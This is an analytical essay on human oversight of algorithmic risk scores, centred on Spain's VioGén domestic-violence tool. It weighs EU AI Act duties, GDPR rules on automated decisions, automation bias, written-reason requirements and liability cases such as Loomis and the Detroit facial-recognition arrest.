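Article 14 of the Act requires the provider, usually the developer, to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias and stop the system. They must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse" the output in any particular situation. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as of July 2026.

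Spain's rule that officers may raise a VioGén level but not lower it fits poorly with that last requirement. However, the Act requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the ministry could argue that a ban on lowering levels is proportionate because it protects women.

Article 26 covers the body that uses the system, such as a police force. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, that body must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The article doesn't mention giving them time. The body must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. The Manchester researchers counted attacks over 12 months, so a force that kept its logs for only six could have deleted them before some of the attacks happened.

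Neither article requires officers to give written reasons for overriding or accepting a score. Such a duty could still arise indirectly, because Article 14 lets the provider specify oversight measures for the agency to carry out. If the provider's instructions required officers to explain every override, the agency would have to comply. National law can also impose such a duty.

The Act is stricter about police who use facial recognition on recorded images. They must document each use in the police file, whatever they conclude from the match, but the Act doesn't explicitly require them to record their reasoning.

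Article 86 comes closer to a duty to give reasons. People seriously affected by a decision can ask the agency to explain the role a high-risk system played in it and the main elements of the decision. This right covers accepted scores as well as overrides, but the agency has to explain only afterwards and on request. An agency that keeps notes only on overrides might struggle to explain why an officer accepted a low score a year earlier.

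*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that because the Act focuses too much on providers, it does not deal properly with design and context as causes of automation bias. A software company can put a warning on the screen, but only the police force can reduce an officer's caseload. A warning alone may do little, since the students in Skitka's study gained nothing from seeing the word "Verify" with every instruction.

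### A later start date

The duties in Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply to police tools from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards that providers can use to show compliance were not ready. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), which was updated that month.

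Public authorities have even longer, until 2 August 2030, to bring systems already in use on 2 December 2027 into compliance. They must comply earlier if a system's design changes significantly after that date. The 2025 reform of VioGén therefore doesn't bring the deadline forward, but a substantially new form in 2028 might.

In the abstract of his July 2026 article, Martínez Cristóbal says his research establishes that the Act's oversight mandate is ineffective in practice. The delay weakens this claim, because no police force was yet required to comply with the mandate, and VioGén's record can at most show how officers behaved without it. In his conclusion, he says more cautiously that the mandate risks being ineffective.

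### Does a fixed-weight score count as AI?

These duties apply only if the tool is an AI system, the first condition in the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026). The Commission's "classic example" therefore doesn't settle whether VioGén is covered.

Springlex's *Article 14 Human oversight*, from an online edition of the Act, includes the legal definition of an AI system. Such a system is machine-based, has some degree of autonomy, and "infers" from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations. It "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" but doesn't have to, so VioGén isn't exempt just because its weights stay fixed as it runs.

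It is harder to say whether adding up fixed weights counts as inferring. The Act's introductory text excludes systems that only carry out rules defined solely by people. The ministry could argue that VioGén is one of these, because an officer who knew the weights could work out the total on paper. But VioGén's developers built the form from data on past cases, so its rules do not come solely from people. Under the same text, inference can happen while a system is being built, which also favours including VioGén.

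The 2026 amendments slightly strengthen the critics' case. A new annex lists expert and knowledge-based systems among the types of AI, which confirms that a system doesn't need machine learning to qualify. However, the annex only sets out which types of system certification bodies may assess, and doesn't change the definition of AI. VioGén probably counts as AI, but the ministry has a reasonable argument that it doesn't.

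According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk under the draft guidelines. The ministry's usual defence, that officers make the final decision, would therefore not help it here.

If VioGén falls outside the definition, Spain could run it without meeting either article. A more sophisticated tool for the same purpose would have to comply, even though a woman wrongly given a low score would be in the same danger with either tool.

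### Decisions taken solely by machine

Older data-protection rules apply whether or not a tool meets the definition of AI. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. A separate directive sets similar limits for police and other criminal law enforcement agencies.

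The most common approach in Green's survey is to restrict or attach conditions to "solely" automated decisions, as 20 of the 41 policies do. Green considers this approach the weakest because, read literally, the rule doesn't apply if a human is involved at all. This gives agencies an incentive to add an official who approves everything.

Regulators have tried to close this gap. European data-protection authorities say oversight must be more than a token gesture, and the British regulator says a rubber stamp is not enough. TechDispatch (2025), a paper on human oversight hosted by Spain's data-protection authority, includes in its list of wrong assumptions the belief that having a human supervisor rules out automated decision-making.

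The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws heavily on the score. The case was about private credit under the GDPR, so it is uncertain whether the court would treat a police risk score the same way. If it did, a lawyer could point to the 95% of VioGén levels that officers leave unchanged. The ministry could reply that officers may have agreed with most of them.

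A written reason could serve as evidence that an officer had really made the decision. This would give the agency a motive to collect reasons whether or not anyone had thought about them, and a stock phrase would be little better evidence than a signature.

### The argument for a signed reason

Spanish law already expects public authorities to justify their decisions. Martínez Cristóbal argues that officials who rely on a score without understanding it can't really justify the decision, because the only reason they can give is that the computer produced the result. If he is right, a duty to justify only overrides leaves out the cases that most need reasons, those in which an official follows a score without understanding it.

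A written reason can also help someone challenge the decision. Sanz Gallardo (2026), in *AI that suggests solutions*, argues that judges can't decide independently if police send them a risk category whose basis they can't examine. Suppose an officer accepts a low score and writes, "He has moved to another city." The woman's lawyer can show that the man came back last week. The lawyer would have nothing as specific to dispute if the officer wrote only "low risk." But the note helps only if the lawyer and the judge see it, and Spain's rules don't require the police report to include such a note.

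Finally, reasons can help an agency correct the tool. If officers often raise levels because a man is stalking his former partner, developers can test whether stalking predicts attacks. To do that, they also need cases in which officers heard about stalking but left the level low. Suppose officers raised the level in 100 stalking cases and five of the women were then attacked. Without the other stalking cases for comparison, developers can't tell whether 5% is high, or whether the extra protection kept it down. A two-sided duty would provide more of these cases, as long as officers wrote down what they had heard and not just "I agree".

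### Green's case against relying on the official

Green thinks policies like these place too heavy a burden on the officials who use the algorithms. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because they expect it to predict better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes. He argues that most research shows people do this badly. Seven of the policies he surveyed call for "meaningful" oversight, but none defines the term.

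His second objection is that human review lets an agency shift blame. The agency can praise a tool's accuracy when it adopts it and point to human review when someone complains. Austria's public employment service, for example, promoted its algorithm as objective and precise, but defended it against criticism as only a "second opinion". If a decision goes wrong, the agency can blame the official, who didn't choose the tool and can't change it.

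Green lists written justification and supervisor approval among the measures that researchers should evaluate, though he doubts that design and training can fully solve the problem. The student experiment by Tao and colleagues has since given some support to a two-sided duty, but it doesn't resolve his objection about blame, because an official may think harder before accepting a score and still be blamed for a badly designed form.

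He proposes that an agency justify an algorithm in writing before using it in important decisions. The agency would have to explain why the tool is suitable and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. It would publish this justification, which the public would have to review and approve before the agency could use the tool. If the tool were untrustworthy or violated fundamental rights, the agency could not justify using it by adding a human reviewer.

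For VioGén, the ministry would need evidence that officers can recognise when to raise the risk level. The published research doesn't provide it. The ministry would also have to justify the ban on lowering levels and show that officers have time to consider information that isn't on the form.

The proposal would have drawbacks too. Martínez Garay and colleagues conclude from limited data that VioGén reduces repeat attacks, so a long approval process for a similar tool could leave women without effective protection. Public scrutiny doesn't guarantee a better tool either. In Pennsylvania, years of opposition led the sentencing commission to weaken its tool until judges ignored it, although Green might prefer that to a flawed tool that judges follow. And a particular woman could not learn from a general justification why the police considered her risk low, so it could not replace reasons in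 individual cases.

### Defensive administration

Martínez Cristóbal calls the official's position "digital defensive administration". An official who departs from the score has to justify the decision alone and takes the blame if it ends badly. If the official follows the score, people treat a bad outcome as a fault in the protocol or an ordinary statistical error. He compares this to the old "fear of signing" in public offices. Albright makes a related argument about Kentucky, where a recommendation may have protected lenient judges from blame.

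The account fits Catalan judges better than Spanish police. In one of his examples, an official lowers an abuser's alert level and the abuser attacks again. But VioGén doesn't let officers lower a level, and raising one needlessly mostly wastes police time. An officer who mainly feared blame for an attack would therefore have a reason to raise more levels rather than accept nearly all of them. Officers might still avoid raising levels because of their workload, or because they think their superiors want them to follow the program.

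He also offers little direct evidence of how officials behave. His figure that workers accept 70% to 90% of algorithmic recommendations comes from a company's blog. His argument about blame is mainly legal and sociological, and he does not measure how often officials decided against an override out of fear.

His main conclusion is that automation bias is a predictable result of how agencies arrange the work, and not just an individual's lapse. He wants agencies to give officials enough time for each case, train them to understand the tool and protect those who disagree with a score for good reasons. An investigation after an attack would then examine the officer's workload and the design of the form as well as the officer's decision.

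Officials can still be accountable for some failures when the organisation is responsible. An officer who ignores an explicit death threat should have to explain why. But if the force allows ten minutes per victim, it's unfair to hold the officer responsible for everything a longer interview would have revealed.

### An attack after a low score

The following cases are hypothetical. A woman tells Officer Mora that her former husband has been waiting outside her workplace. The form has no question about this, and the program rates her risk as low. Mora accepts the rating, and three weeks later the man attacks her. Officer Vidal hears the same thing from another woman and raises her rating from low to medium. Police patrol her street for three months, and no attack occurs. In another country, where officers may also lower ratings, Officer Lund lowers one from high to medium, and an attack follows.

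| Decision and outcome | Officer's note, one-sided duty | Officer's note, two-sided duty | What the agency should explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mora accepts a low level, and an attack follows | None | Why low seemed right | Why the form omits stalking, and how much time Mora had |
| Vidal raises a low level, and no attack follows | Why the level should be higher | The same | Whether the patrols left other women with less protection |
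| Lund lowers a high level, and an attack follows | Why the level should be lower | The same | Who reviewed the change |

Under a one-sided duty, only Vidal and Lund have to write anything. When investigators open Mora's file, they find the answers on the form and a low score. They can't tell whether Mora considered the man's behaviour and thought it harmless, or never thought about it. If Mora didn't write down what the woman said, her family may also struggle to prove that the police knew.

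With a two-sided duty, Mora might have written, "He waits outside her work but has not approached her." Writing this might have led Mora to reconsider and raise the level. If not, the note would at least show what the police knew and why they did not act on it. It would also leave Mora more exposed, because the ministry could present the attack as one officer's misjudgement even though its own form left out stalking. Preventing this would require a matching duty on the agency, which neither kind of duty to give reasons includes.

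Vidal's decision is the hardest to judge. The patrols may have kept the man away, so the absence of an attack doesn't prove the override wrong. Vidal's note lets a supervisor judge whether the decision was reasonable on the evening it was made. Lund's note does the same, but Lund will probably face much harsher questions because someone was hurt.

### Where responsibility has fallen

A Spanish case shows that following a low score doesn't always protect the authorities from liability. In 2016 Stefany González Escarraman, who lived near Seville, reported her husband for violence, and VioGén rated her risk as negligible. A judge refused her a restraining order, citing the score and her husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband killed her about a month later. In 2020 her family won a case against the state for failing to assess the risk properly and protect her, according to the 2024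 New York Times article on VioGén.

The family claimed against the state because Spanish law makes the administration, not the individual official, liable to the victim. After paying, the administration must seek to recover the money from an official who acted intentionally or with gross negligence. A written reason could help the official by showing that a wrong decision was not grossly negligent. Because the organisation is financially responsible first, Martínez Cristóbal overstates the problem when he describes an official who bears everything alone, though he could still be right about discipline, publicity and careers.

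Police in Detroit wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. Green reports that the companies behind the technology blamed the people using it, while the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible, because they had put an unreliable system into use. The chief himself had said that it was wrong 96% of the time. In 2024 the city settled the man's lawsuit for $300,000 and agreed to ban arrests based on facial recognition alone. The case shows that officers can be punished for relying on an algorithm, although it involved a face match rather than a risk score.

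In Wisconsin, human discretion helped defeat a legal challenge to the use of COMPAS, a commercial risk score, in sentencing. Eric Loomis argued that its use in his case had violated his rights. The state's supreme court ruled in 2016 that judges could consider such scores but not let them determine the sentence, and it required written warnings about the tool's limits. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that if scores may inform only decisions that judges would have made anyway, there is no point in using them. The ruling also shows how a stated reason can protect a decision from challenge, since a judge can say that the score made no difference and the defendant has almost no way to test that.

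No official in these cases was punished for overriding a risk score, and Martínez Cristóbal doesn't cite an example either. Officials may still fear punishment. One widely reported case, such as the bail decision that led to calls for the Milwaukee district attorney's removal, could discourage overrides for years, even in places where no official has lost a job for overriding a score.
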